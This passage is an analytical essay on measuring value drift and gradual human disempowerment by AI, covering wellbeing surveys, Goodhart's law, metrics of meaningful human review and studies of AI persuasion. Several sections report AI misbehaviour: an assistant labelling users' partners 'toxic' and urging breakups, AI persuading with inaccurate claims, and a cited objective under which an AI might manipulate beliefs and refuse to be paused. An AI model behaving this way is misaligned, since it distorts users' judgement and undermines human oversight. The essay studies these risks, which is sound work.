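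Their correction depends on people's memories. In an earlier study of more than 50,000 people in Britain, Germany and France, the same two economists found that happy people remembered more improvement in their lives than they had reported at the time, and unhappy people remembered more deterioration. Some of the apparent rescaling in America could therefore be due to faulty memory. It is safest to treat a flat line on a wellbeing chart as weak evidence that nothing has changed. Measures that do not depend on anyone's idea of the best possible life, such as hours of sleep or evenings with friends, are a useful check on it.

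### Saying one thing and living another

The clearest sign of drift would be a widening gap in these records between what people say they value and how they live. For example, people might still rate friendship highly while spending less time with friends every year.

The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on loneliness reported that the time Americans spent with friends in person fell from about 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020. The pandemic exaggerated the end of that decline. Some people may have been glad to spend less time with friends. To tell whether the rest of the decline went against Americans' values, one would need survey answers from the same years about how important friends were to them and whether they wanted to see more of them.

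Stated values are often too uniform to show change. VanderWeele told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that "almost everyone says all of these things are very important", referring to the parts of flourishing. If nearly everyone gives the highest answer, people could come to care much less before the survey results changed. Questions that force a choice are better. The World Values Survey lets people pick at most five qualities that children should learn, so choosing obedience means leaving something else out. However, interviewers did not always enforce the limit, and about 5 per cent of respondents picked more than five.

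The Global Flourishing Study now asks the same people how they are doing and how much they value each part of flourishing. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) describes the questions about values, an extra set given between the first two waves or with the second. Researchers can therefore look for people who value relationships highly but whose relationships are getting worse.

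Keeping those people in the study has proved difficult. Of the 207,919 who took part in the first wave, including a later sample from mainland China, 62 per cent answered the second and 54 per cent the third. In Hong Kong only 13 per cent answered the third. The people who missed the second wave had started with slightly lower flourishing, averaging 7.06 against 7.16 for those who stayed. Leaving them out would raise the starting average from 7.12 to 7.16 without anyone's life having improved. If flourishing were falling by 0.01 a year, that error would hide four years of decline. Statistical weighting corrects for some of the losses, but the weighted share of people with at least 16 years of education still rose from 21 to 26 per cent between the first two waves. Gallup is now collecting the fourth wave, and later ones depend on funding.

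Adaptive preferences can also close the gap between what people say they value and how they live, since people may stop valuing what they have lost. The order of events can help show whether this happened. If people first say they care less about religious services and then stop going, they probably made a choice. If services first become hard to attend and people start to care less about them ten years later, adaptation is more likely. This evidence is only suggestive, because a third change could have caused both. The comparison also requires records from before the gap opened, since a survey that started after it closed would show a contented population living by its values.

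### When a measure becomes a target

Governments now want wellbeing measures to guide policy. In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed experts to propose a limited set of indicators that would go beyond GDP. *Secretary-General’s High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (United Nations, 2026) warns that relying on GDP alone can hide losses in other parts of life while the economy grows. The experts published their report, *Counting What Counts* (High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026), on 7 May 2026. It contains 31 indicators, according to IISD, which reports on sustainable development. On the day of publication, member states began UN consultations on what to do next.

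In a single index, a rise in income can cancel out a loss of safety. Separate indicators prevent this, but having many of them produces more false alarms. If nothing has really changed, and each of the 31 indicators has an independent 5 per cent chance of appearing to change, the chance that at least one will appear to is 1 − 0.95³¹, or about 80 per cent.

A more serious problem begins when officials try to improve the figures. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once governments rely on it for control. People usually state this more bluntly as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A ministry that has to raise reported life satisfaction could improve people's lives, but it could also raise the figure by running the survey in spring, when people may report being more satisfied.

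Bostrom compared the formulas economists use to judge public policy with the way a chess program evaluates a position. The program cannot calculate every line of play to the end of the game, so it searches some moves ahead and then adds up a rough score for features such as the number of pieces, their mobility and the safety of the king. A social welfare function similarly combines indicators such as GDP into a rough score, and Bostrom called it "a useful approximation of true value".

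Chess players can improve their approximation because each game has a result. In the same talk, Bostrom suggested that people get similar feedback on ordinary human goals, since billions have already tried to live good lives. A civilisation changing in ways that nobody has experienced gets much less of this feedback, so it could follow its formula for a century without learning that the formula had left something out.

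Searching harder for a high score also makes the approximation less trustworthy. Suppose that a measure equals true value plus an error, and that the two vary independently among policies, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If a government picks the policy with the highest measure out of ten, it can expect the measure to be about 2.2 above average and the true value about 1.1 above. If it picks the best of a thousand, it can expect about 4.6 and 2.3. The second policy is better, but the measure exaggerates its benefit by 2.3 instead of 1.1. This is a mild case because the errors are random. If some policies raise the measure by damaging what it is supposed to represent, a wider search is more likely to find them, and the true value can fall while the measure rises.

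In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected machine learning to make people much better at achieving what they can measure, but not much better at achieving what they can't. He contrasts raising people's reported life satisfaction with helping them live well, and reducing reported crime with preventing crime. People can already do all of these things, but changing a reported figure gives quick, clear feedback, which a system can use to learn by trial and error. In his account, measured economic growth continues while people gradually lose the ability to steer the economy towards anything else.

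One defence is to keep some measures that nobody is rewarded for improving, and to compare them with the targets. If reported satisfaction rises after a government starts rewarding it, while sleep, suicide rates and time with friends stay the same, the reports have probably become less reliable. Christiano expected people to manage for a while by noticing such failures and choosing better measures. He thought these corrections would eventually fail, because the systems would become too complicated for people to find the faults by reasoning. People would then have to find the faults by trial and error too, and choose a measure of whether the corrections were working.

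## Measuring how much influence people still have

People can replace a bad measure only while they have the power to do so. A civilisation could therefore also track how much influence people have over the economy, politics and culture, whatever they want to use it for. This avoids the choice between original values (V0) and later ones (Vt), because people who keep their influence can act on either and can reverse a change they come to regret.

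Measuring influence cannot fully replace measuring values, though. Early farmers made all their own decisions, but competition may still have led them into a way of life that most foragers would not have chosen. The cultural drift Hanson describes would also leave humans in charge. A loss of influence does show that a society is becoming less able to correct drift, whatever its cause.

### Why institutions serve people

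*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have money to spend. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives those people some bargaining power. Ideas and customs spread through human minds, so a custom that ruined everyone who adopted it would not usually spread for long.

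People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, buying, striking and making laws. Replacing people weakens both this deliberate control and the implicit tie that comes from needing them. If an army replaces its soldiers with autonomous drones, the government no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, and it has less reason to keep young people healthy and loyal. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, thinks democracy came from competitive pressure, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies.

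States that live on oil revenue offer some evidence for this view, since many of them are less accountable to their citizens than states that rely on taxes. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, though it is unclear for how long.

Pressure in one system can spread to the others. A company that makes its money without employees can spend some of it on lobbying for weaker rules and on media that make weaker rules seem normal. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, complained that people who discuss the problem keep counting on one system to make up for what happens in another. If he says automation will reduce people's economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute income. If he says states will need their citizens less, they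 point to culture and democratic institutions. He accepts that each reply is reasonable in isolation, but the same loss of reliance on humans weakens all three systems.

Any estimate of the risk depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently. Three safeguards that each have a 10 per cent chance of failing will all fail together one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if a single cause always brings down all three.

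### A smaller share of a larger total

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks while their living standards stay the same or improve. In absolute disempowerment, people lose things they used to have, and may become unable to secure food or housing.

Growth can hide a relative loss of influence, as it did for the eudaemonic agents, who grew richer while their share of wealth shrank. The same could happen to wages. Suppose an economy grows by 10 per cent a year for fifteen years while wages fall from 60 to 20 per cent of output. If the share falls by the same proportion each year, total wages still rise by about 2 per cent a year and end up 39 per cent higher. They would end up lower than they started only if their share of output fell below about 14 per cent.

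A falling share of influence is not always bad. Aristocrats lost relative power during the Industrial Revolution, and few people now want them to regain it. But most of that power went to other people, whereas in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, influence may pass to systems that do not represent anyone.

Whether people could recover lost influence also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the permanent disempowerment of living people as the loss of both meaningful influence and, permanently, any realistic way to restore it. A trend in shares provides evidence about whether people are losing influence, but little about whether they could get it back.

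### Economic measures

Labour's share of output is the oldest measure that Kulveit and colleagues propose. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly series for the non-farm business sector begins in 1947. The share was above 60 per cent for most of the period before 2000 and had fallen to about 54 per cent by the third quarter of 2025.

The fall in this series is worrying, but much of it came in the 2000s, long before companies had language models that could do office work. Economists have blamed globalisation, weaker unions, the growth of dominant firms and earlier kinds of automation. The series is therefore a poor guide to AI's effect so far, though a much faster fall from here would be harder to explain without AI.

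Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. No statistical office publishes this figure. National accounts record data centres and software as capital, so the income they earn is mixed with income from other capital, such as lorries and warehouses. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, but it counts a firm that uses AI to edit emails the same as one that lets AI set prices.

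Even a good estimate of AI's share of GDP could understate AI's role, because it would measure payments rather than work done. If a company replaces a legal team that cost £1 million a year with an AI service that costs £50,000, AI's income rises by only £50,000 although it has taken over all the team's work. Competition between AI suppliers could keep AI's income low even if AI did nearly everything. It would be safer to also measure the share of tasks or decisions that AI handles.

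The proposed measures that concern decisions include the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. I know of no regular public data on either. Companies have little reason to publish such figures, and they would first have to agree on what counts as a "major" decision and what counts as supervision. Kulveit and colleagues also propose comparing wealth in AI-heavy industries with wealth in industries that still rely on people. Statistical offices already publish profits and wages by industry, but there is no agreed list of AI-heavy industries.

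### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies come closest to publishing data over time on who makes decisions. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

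The share that Claude leads is much more relevant to influence than the share it writes, because an AI could write all of a program that people had designed and checked. But the 26 per cent covers work that people supervise, so it doesn't measure how much happens without them.

Anthropic produced these figures and used its own models for the ratings behind the 26 per cent. If Claude's ratings overstate its contribution, the figure will be too high. If the amount of overstatement changes between versions, the trend will also be wrong. A company may want to impress investors with a high number, or to reassure regulators with a low one. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is probably too large to come from rating errors alone, but outsiders would need to rate a sample of the same work to be confident of its size.

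OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that "people still set our research priorities". According to Help Net Security, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Measuring this share repeatedly would be useful, because a fall would show that people were intervening less in work they still nominally direct. It would not show whether this was because the agents had improved or because people were too busy to check.

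### Counting decisions that people really review

Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, gives a simple formula for how much of a process remains in human hands:

*A* = 1 − *N*auto ÷ *N*total.

*N*total is the number of decisions in some period, and *N*auto is the number of those decisions that a system carries out without "meaningful human review, override opportunity, or contestability". If *A* is 1, people had a real part in every decision. In Basir's example of an emergency-room triage system, *A* must stay at or above 0.8.

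The value of *A* depends mostly on what counts as "meaningful". A benefits office might decide 10,000 claims a month, with software settling 1,500 alone and officials signing off the other 8,500. If every signature counts as review, *A* is 1 − 1,500 ÷ 10,000, or 0.85, and the office passes the 0.8 test.

Now suppose a proper review takes 15 minutes and the officials have 600 hours a month for it. They can properly review at most 2,400 claims a month, however many they sign, so *A* is at most 0.24 and the office fails badly. An inspector could work this out from staffing records without watching anybody work. The gap would widen unnoticed if the number of claims grew and the number of officials did not.

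RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. A low override rate could mean that the recommendations are usually right or that people have stopped checking them. Basir's "reliance meters" would help to distinguish these cases by also recording hesitation and repeated acceptance without review.

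A more direct test is to plant errors. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to check that screeners are paying attention. If a benefits office planted 100 wrong recommendations and officials caught 30, their signatures would be much weaker evidence of human influence than they appeared.

The formula also gives every decision the same weight. A government could keep people in charge of 9,999 library fines, hand over one decision about going to war, and score 0.9999.

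*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) instead recommends tracking the human share of "decisive coalitions", which are groups that get their way whenever their members agree. The term comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions.

On a board of nine that decides by majority, five human members can settle any question without the four AI members. Replacing one human with an AI transfers that power to the AIs, although the human share of seats falls only from 56 to 44 per cent. Real boards do not usually give AI systems votes, so the more likely problem is that the human members all follow the same AI's advice, which counting seats would not detect.

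### Cultural measures

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring what share of widely consumed content is created mainly by AI. In November 2025, the music service Deezer reported that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, but that such tracks accounted for only about 0.5 per cent of listening. The share of uploads would therefore greatly exaggerate AI's influence on what people hear.

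The share of listening that goes to AI-made music could understate AI's influence, since a recommendation system may choose which human songs people hear. Mixed authorship also makes influence hard to measure. A journalist might write an article from an AI's outline or rewrite an AI's draft, and any software that tries to detect AI text will mislabel some human text as AI and some AI text as human.

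Another proposed measure is how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, reported in 2025 that 72 per cent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. Because this figure includes teenagers who tried one only once, it shows little about how deep the relationships are. Companies have much better evidence in their conversation logs, and *Who's in Charge?* uses such data to study how assistants can distort users' beliefs and values.

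Kulveit and colleagues would also study how culture passes between people as AI becomes more common. This is the hardest of their cultural measures to quantify. Researchers could ask teenagers every few years where they learned a slang word, a recipe or a political opinion, and count how often they name a friend, a parent or a chatbot. I know of no long-running survey that does this, and people often forget where they picked things up.

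### Political measures

One proposed political measure is the complexity of legislation, a rough guide to whether people can understand their own laws. Parliaments publish their laws, so researchers can easily count words, cross-references and exceptions. But laws were long and obscure well before AI. AI could also make the measure misleading by drafting short, clear laws that no legislator had thought about, or by explaining complicated ones so well that more people understood them.

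A record of where governments use AI would be more informative. American federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses in their 2024 inventories, but these leave out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Kulveit and colleagues specifically wanted to track AI in security forces, where a loss of human control could be hardest to reverse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they had ceded authority. It also warns that nobody yet has a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone.

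They would also track how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. There is plenty of data on democracy in general. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) draws on a dataset of more than 600 attributes of democracy, covering 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025. International IDEA (2026) uses 155 indicators for 174 countries from 1975 to 2025, and does not combine them into a single index of democracy.

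These datasets are good for detecting a rigged election or a captured court. They are less suited to a country where elections stay free and courts stay independent, but officials approve whatever an AI recommends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that people could keep formal authority while losing effective influence.

Comparing policy with what the public wants would be more revealing. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did this in 2014 for 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States. Once they controlled for what rich people and interest groups wanted, the opinions of average citizens made almost no difference. Other political scientists dispute the result, partly because rich and average Americans agree about most issues. If it is even roughly right, ordinary people's influence was already low before AI, so this measure would have little room to fall further.

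### Influence compared with what

There is no agreed baseline for judging whether people have lost influence. Even now, a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot reliably get a particular data centre shut down, because its owners have legal protections. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that somebody has to judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. The scale also does not specify how influence is distributed, so a democracy and a country where a few people make every decision could get the same score.

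*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses what a person could have achieved alone as the reference point for measuring the effect of an AI's advice on them. Its index is that amount minus what the person can expect to achieve by acting on the advice, with both scored by the goals they had at the start. If they could have scored 70 alone and can expect 55 with the AI, the index is 15. If a helpful AI raised their expected score to 90, the index would be −20.

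Even for one person, the index leaves out cases where the AI changes what the person wants. A civilisation also has no equivalent of the person who acts alone. A society can still compare its present influence with its past influence, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 on a consistent scale is informative even if nobody knows what the score should be. But this raises some of the same difficulty as V0, because the society has to choose a starting year and decide whether influence was fairly shared then.

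### When handing over decisions is reasonable

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for apparently assuming that handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an AI which shared their aims and pursued them better could increase their effective control. He adds that refusing to use it could be a grave mistake. On this view, a fall in Basir's *A* might be good, just as a patient does better by leaving an operation to a surgeon.

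This is a serious problem for any count of human decisions. Kulveit answers similar arguments by asking whom the AI would serve. A very capable AI will probably come from a powerful company or government, and by then weaker AI systems will already have changed those institutions' incentives. It may therefore serve the institution better than it serves the people the institution is supposed to represent.

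I think the most useful distinction is between decisions people could take back from an AI and those they couldn't. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. A hospital could run one ward without its AI for a day each month and compare the results. The hospital has delegated a task if the staff cope, but it depends on the AI if they no longer know how to do the task, even if the AI has served every patient well.

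### Whether everyone would lose influence

Davidson also doubts the economic argument. If AI replaces paid human work, he says, the income will go to the owners of capital, who by default will be human. AI systems might earn nothing, or only enough to cover their running costs, and governments could tax anything above that. He expects a small group of people to end up with most of the power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

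Kulveit replied that income in somebody's name does not guarantee influence. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue for His Majesty, but the king has little say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. Davidson answered that they already depend on it completely. A defender of the paper pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while somebody who lives entirely on capital and loses it may have nothing left.

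Kings lost power partly through open conflict, so the comparison with them supports Kulveit's argument less than it first appears to. Charles I was executed after a civil war, and Parliament replaced James II in a revolution. A detector that recorded only open conflict would have caught much of the change.

They also disagree about culture. Davidson expects people with money to control what AI produces through what they buy. Kulveit thinks this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. His example is social media accounts whose owners have almost no wealth but influence some of the richest people in the world. This seems right to me as far as it goes, so it is worth measuring where people's opinions come from even when humans hold all the money.

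Davidson then tried to make the best case for the paper and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, hundreds of companies compete to sell AI products, and people gradually adopt beliefs that justify giving AI systems more control. Rigorous studies correctly show that the most popular AIs give worse information about the danger, but the findings change nothing because most people prefer AIs that play it down and ignore the studies.

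The dispute is a good reason for monitors to report how influence is distributed among people as well as the human total. Suppose the human share of income is 100 per cent in two countries, but in one of them a hundred people receive 90 per cent of the income. Most people in that country may have lost nearly all their economic power, and the human share alone would not show it.

### Targets and thresholds

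A measure of influence might also become an objective for the AI systems it is supposed to monitor. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that an AI should try to increase a formal measure of human power and share it fairly among people. The proposal has many attractive effects, but the paper notes that the AI might also manipulate what people believe and might sometimes refuse to let them pause or destroy it. Goodhart's problem therefore applies to influence as much as to life satisfaction.

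Nobody knows how low influence can fall before people lose the ability to recover it. Kulveit and colleagues list the search for such thresholds as a research priority. Basir's 0.8 is an example of a limit that a hospital might set, not an estimate of such a threshold, and he leaves the choice of limits to whoever governs the system.

In some cases, a community's knowledge may decline past a tipping point. MIT reports a theoretical model in which accurate AI advice gives people less reason to learn things for themselves. The community's general knowledge depends on their individual efforts, so it shrinks. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI does more harm than good and can push the community's knowledge past the tipping point. A monitor that tracked only the quality of people's decisions might show improvement as the AI became more accurate, even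 while people were losing the knowledge they would need to manage without it. The model does not establish where the tipping point lies in any real community, so for now a monitor could show that knowledge was falling but not how much further it could safely fall.

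## Measuring whether AI use changes what people value

Researchers can now look for value drift while a technology is still spreading, because hundreds of millions of people talk to AI assistants each week and many ask them for personal advice. But most of the evidence so far is about opinions, which people can change without changing the values behind them.

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, gives the example of somebody deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An AI might lead them to believe that the forest is only degraded scrubland, which would change their opinion of the project but not how much they care about nature. It might instead pressure them into putting economic needs above the environment, which would distort their value judgement. Or it might draft a public comment that does not express their views, and they might send it anyway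 to save time.

The study defines "situational disempowerment" as the extent to which people's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentic to their values, or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers define values as principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences.

Value drift includes cases where people's way of life has merely stopped serving their values, but situational disempowerment does not. For example, someone who values lasting friendships but whose friends have all moved away is not situationally disempowered, because they still see their situation clearly and act on their values.

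### What 1.5 million conversations show

A transcript rarely shows what somebody valued before the conversation began, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a conversation was the kind that could distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. For value judgements, they looked for users handing moral questions over to the AI.

The study sampled about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. The table combines rates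 from the study with more detailed rates from Anthropic's summary of it.

| | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. In the severe cases involving value judgements, users repeatedly asked questions such as "am I wrong?" Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told some users to leave them, and users rarely disagreed.

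Some people ask an AI for moral verdicts, but this doesn't show that their values change as a result. A woman who asks whether her partner is manipulative may be applying values she already has to a confusing situation. If Claude tells her that he is, she may think worse of him but still want the same things from a relationship.

The lack of actual distortion in the value-judgement row is also weak evidence, because the researchers could detect distortion only if users recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation.

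The ratings are approximate. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who called every conversation "mild" would fail only when the human had chosen "severe".

The effect on society also depends on how the severe conversations are spread among people. Suppose that everyone has 200 conversations a year and that each has the same 1 in 2,100 chance of severe potential for value-judgement distortion. About 9 per cent of people would then have at least one such conversation a year. At the other extreme, 1 person in 2,100 could have only severe conversations, while everyone else had none. The first pattern would be a mild influence on a large part of society, while the second would be a serious problem for a few people. *Who's in Charge?* did not follow users from one conversation to the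 next, so its rates fit either pattern.

### A rising trend and satisfied users

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers studied the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The share rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase.

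The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential might have risen because people's reasons for giving ratings changed. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and another 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 30 conversations go from 3 per cent of the total to 3.75 per cent. The researchers raise this possibility and also suggest that users may have become more comfortable discussing their problems, but they could not determine the cause.

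Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential. Ratings were below average in the few conversations with signs that the user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, partly because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, so a company that tracked only user satisfaction would get no warning about them.

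It could even make the problem worse by training its models on such ratings. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common disempowering ones were. This preference model did not reward them as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, but it did not reliably discourage them either.

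### Changing minds about policy

Unlike transcripts, experiments can measure people's views before and after a conversation and compare them with a control group's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

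The human persuaders in the first experiment included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

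Since the number of factual claims predicted how far people's opinions moved, many people probably changed their beliefs about a policy rather than their values. But the link held whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which ones were. An AI could therefore persuade somebody to support a policy that goes against their values, by misinforming them about its effects.

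When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, most of the effect had faded. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21p compared with the control group, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7p. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. If the conversations had made people care more about distant children, some of the extra generosity should have lasted.

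This is reassuring about single conversations, which in the first experiment lasted about 14 minutes. Regular use could have a larger effect. Suppose each weekly conversation shifts an opinion by half a point, and nine-tenths of the accumulated shift survives each week. If the conversations continued, the total shift would level off at about 5 points, but an experiment with one conversation would find a shift of only half a point.

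### Moral judgements after two weeks

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing values in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their judgement, and four with one that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5, and for a stricter view if it was below 5.

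Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot was meant to push them. Among the 26 people in the analysis who had given some low ratings, the average for those scenarios rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8 among the 47 people who returned. Ratings of the scenarios in the control conversations barely changed.

Some of this movement would probably have happened without any persuasion. People who give an extreme rating tend to give one closer to the average the second time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. If ratings average 6 and people's first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, a first rating of 3.2 would rise to about 3.8 on average, and one of 7.5 would fall to 7.2. The control scenarios would not reveal this, because the rises and falls cancel out in their average. Teng and colleagues report that additional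 analyses ruled out this explanation, but randomly assigning the direction of persuasion would have been more convincing.

Even if the chatbot caused the entire change in ratings, "moral values" in the title is too strong. Participants rated the same scenarios they had discussed, so the chatbot might have persuaded them only that this manager had an excuse. If they now cared less about fairness in general, they should also have become more lenient about acts the chatbot never mentioned. Their views on how severely to punish the same acts changed much less consistently, which also suggests a narrow effect.

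### Weeks of regular use

A few experiments have followed people through repeated conversations with AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers tracked their satisfaction with their social lives and whether they preferred advice from AI or from people.

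The title gives the main finding, which concerns how people experience company more than how much they value it. In the earlier example of companionship and convenience, people's score for companionship would fall while its weight stayed the same. If they then spent less time with friends, their way of life would serve their values less well. They might also start to care less about companionship, but confirming that would take longer than three weeks.

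*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. At the start, they said whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal matters. According to the paper's full title, the support shifted preferences even when people had not chosen it. A preference about whom to confide in is more personal than an opinion about policy. However, all the groups used ChatGPT, so the experiment could not show how preferences would have changed without it.

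People may also become more willing to accept what an AI tells them. In the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants' rate of agreement with the AI rose from a little over a fifth to 28.5 per cent. Their independent thinking, which the researchers measured from the same conversations, did not change. Greater agreement could be a sign of dependence, but it could also be reasonable if the AI had usually been right.

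### When writing becomes more alike

An AI that helps people write can change what they say even when it isn't designed to persuade them. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side. GPT-3 is now very old, but Teng and colleagues cite a more recent study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias.

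Writers may have accepted some of the opinions in their posts only because the suggestions were convenient. The survey shows that some writers also changed their minds, though about one issue and over a short period.

The same distinction applies to studies of variety. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that people who wrote essays with InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, produced more similar essays than people who wrote alone. The model's text caused most of this similarity, while the parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. Barrett Anderson and colleagues found that different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT than when they used another creativity aid. Neither study shows that people came to value the same things.

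A loss of variety in writing could still matter later, because people learn from what they read. A child who grows up with more uniform books and articles will come across fewer ways of thinking. Researchers would have to follow readers as well as writers to find out whether this happens.

### The lock-in hypothesis

AI companies train new models partly on what people write and prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this creates a feedback loop in which a model learns people's beliefs and repeats them back, people become more confident in those beliefs, and the next model learns from them. They argued that the loop could reduce the variety of beliefs until a population settled on false ones that were very hard to correct.

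Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 users who try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user gathers evidence and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everybody. Users treat its report as independent evidence, although some of it came from them, so they count their own evidence twice.

Suppose that the AI gives each user's belief a weight of *λ*₁, and that users give the AI's report a weight of *λ*₂. A piece of evidence reaches the AI with weight *λ*₁ and then returns to *N* − 1 people with weight *λ*₂. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies its total influence by

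(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂.

If this number is at most 1, everybody eventually reaches the truth, but if it is above 1, the group is certain to settle on something false. With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the number is 0.81, so after ten trips an old piece of evidence has about 12 per cent of its original influence. With both weights at 0.11, the number is 1.21, and after ten trips the influence has grown almost sevenfold. Users keep collecting new evidence, but it only adds up, while the influence of old evidence multiplies, so early errors come to dominate.

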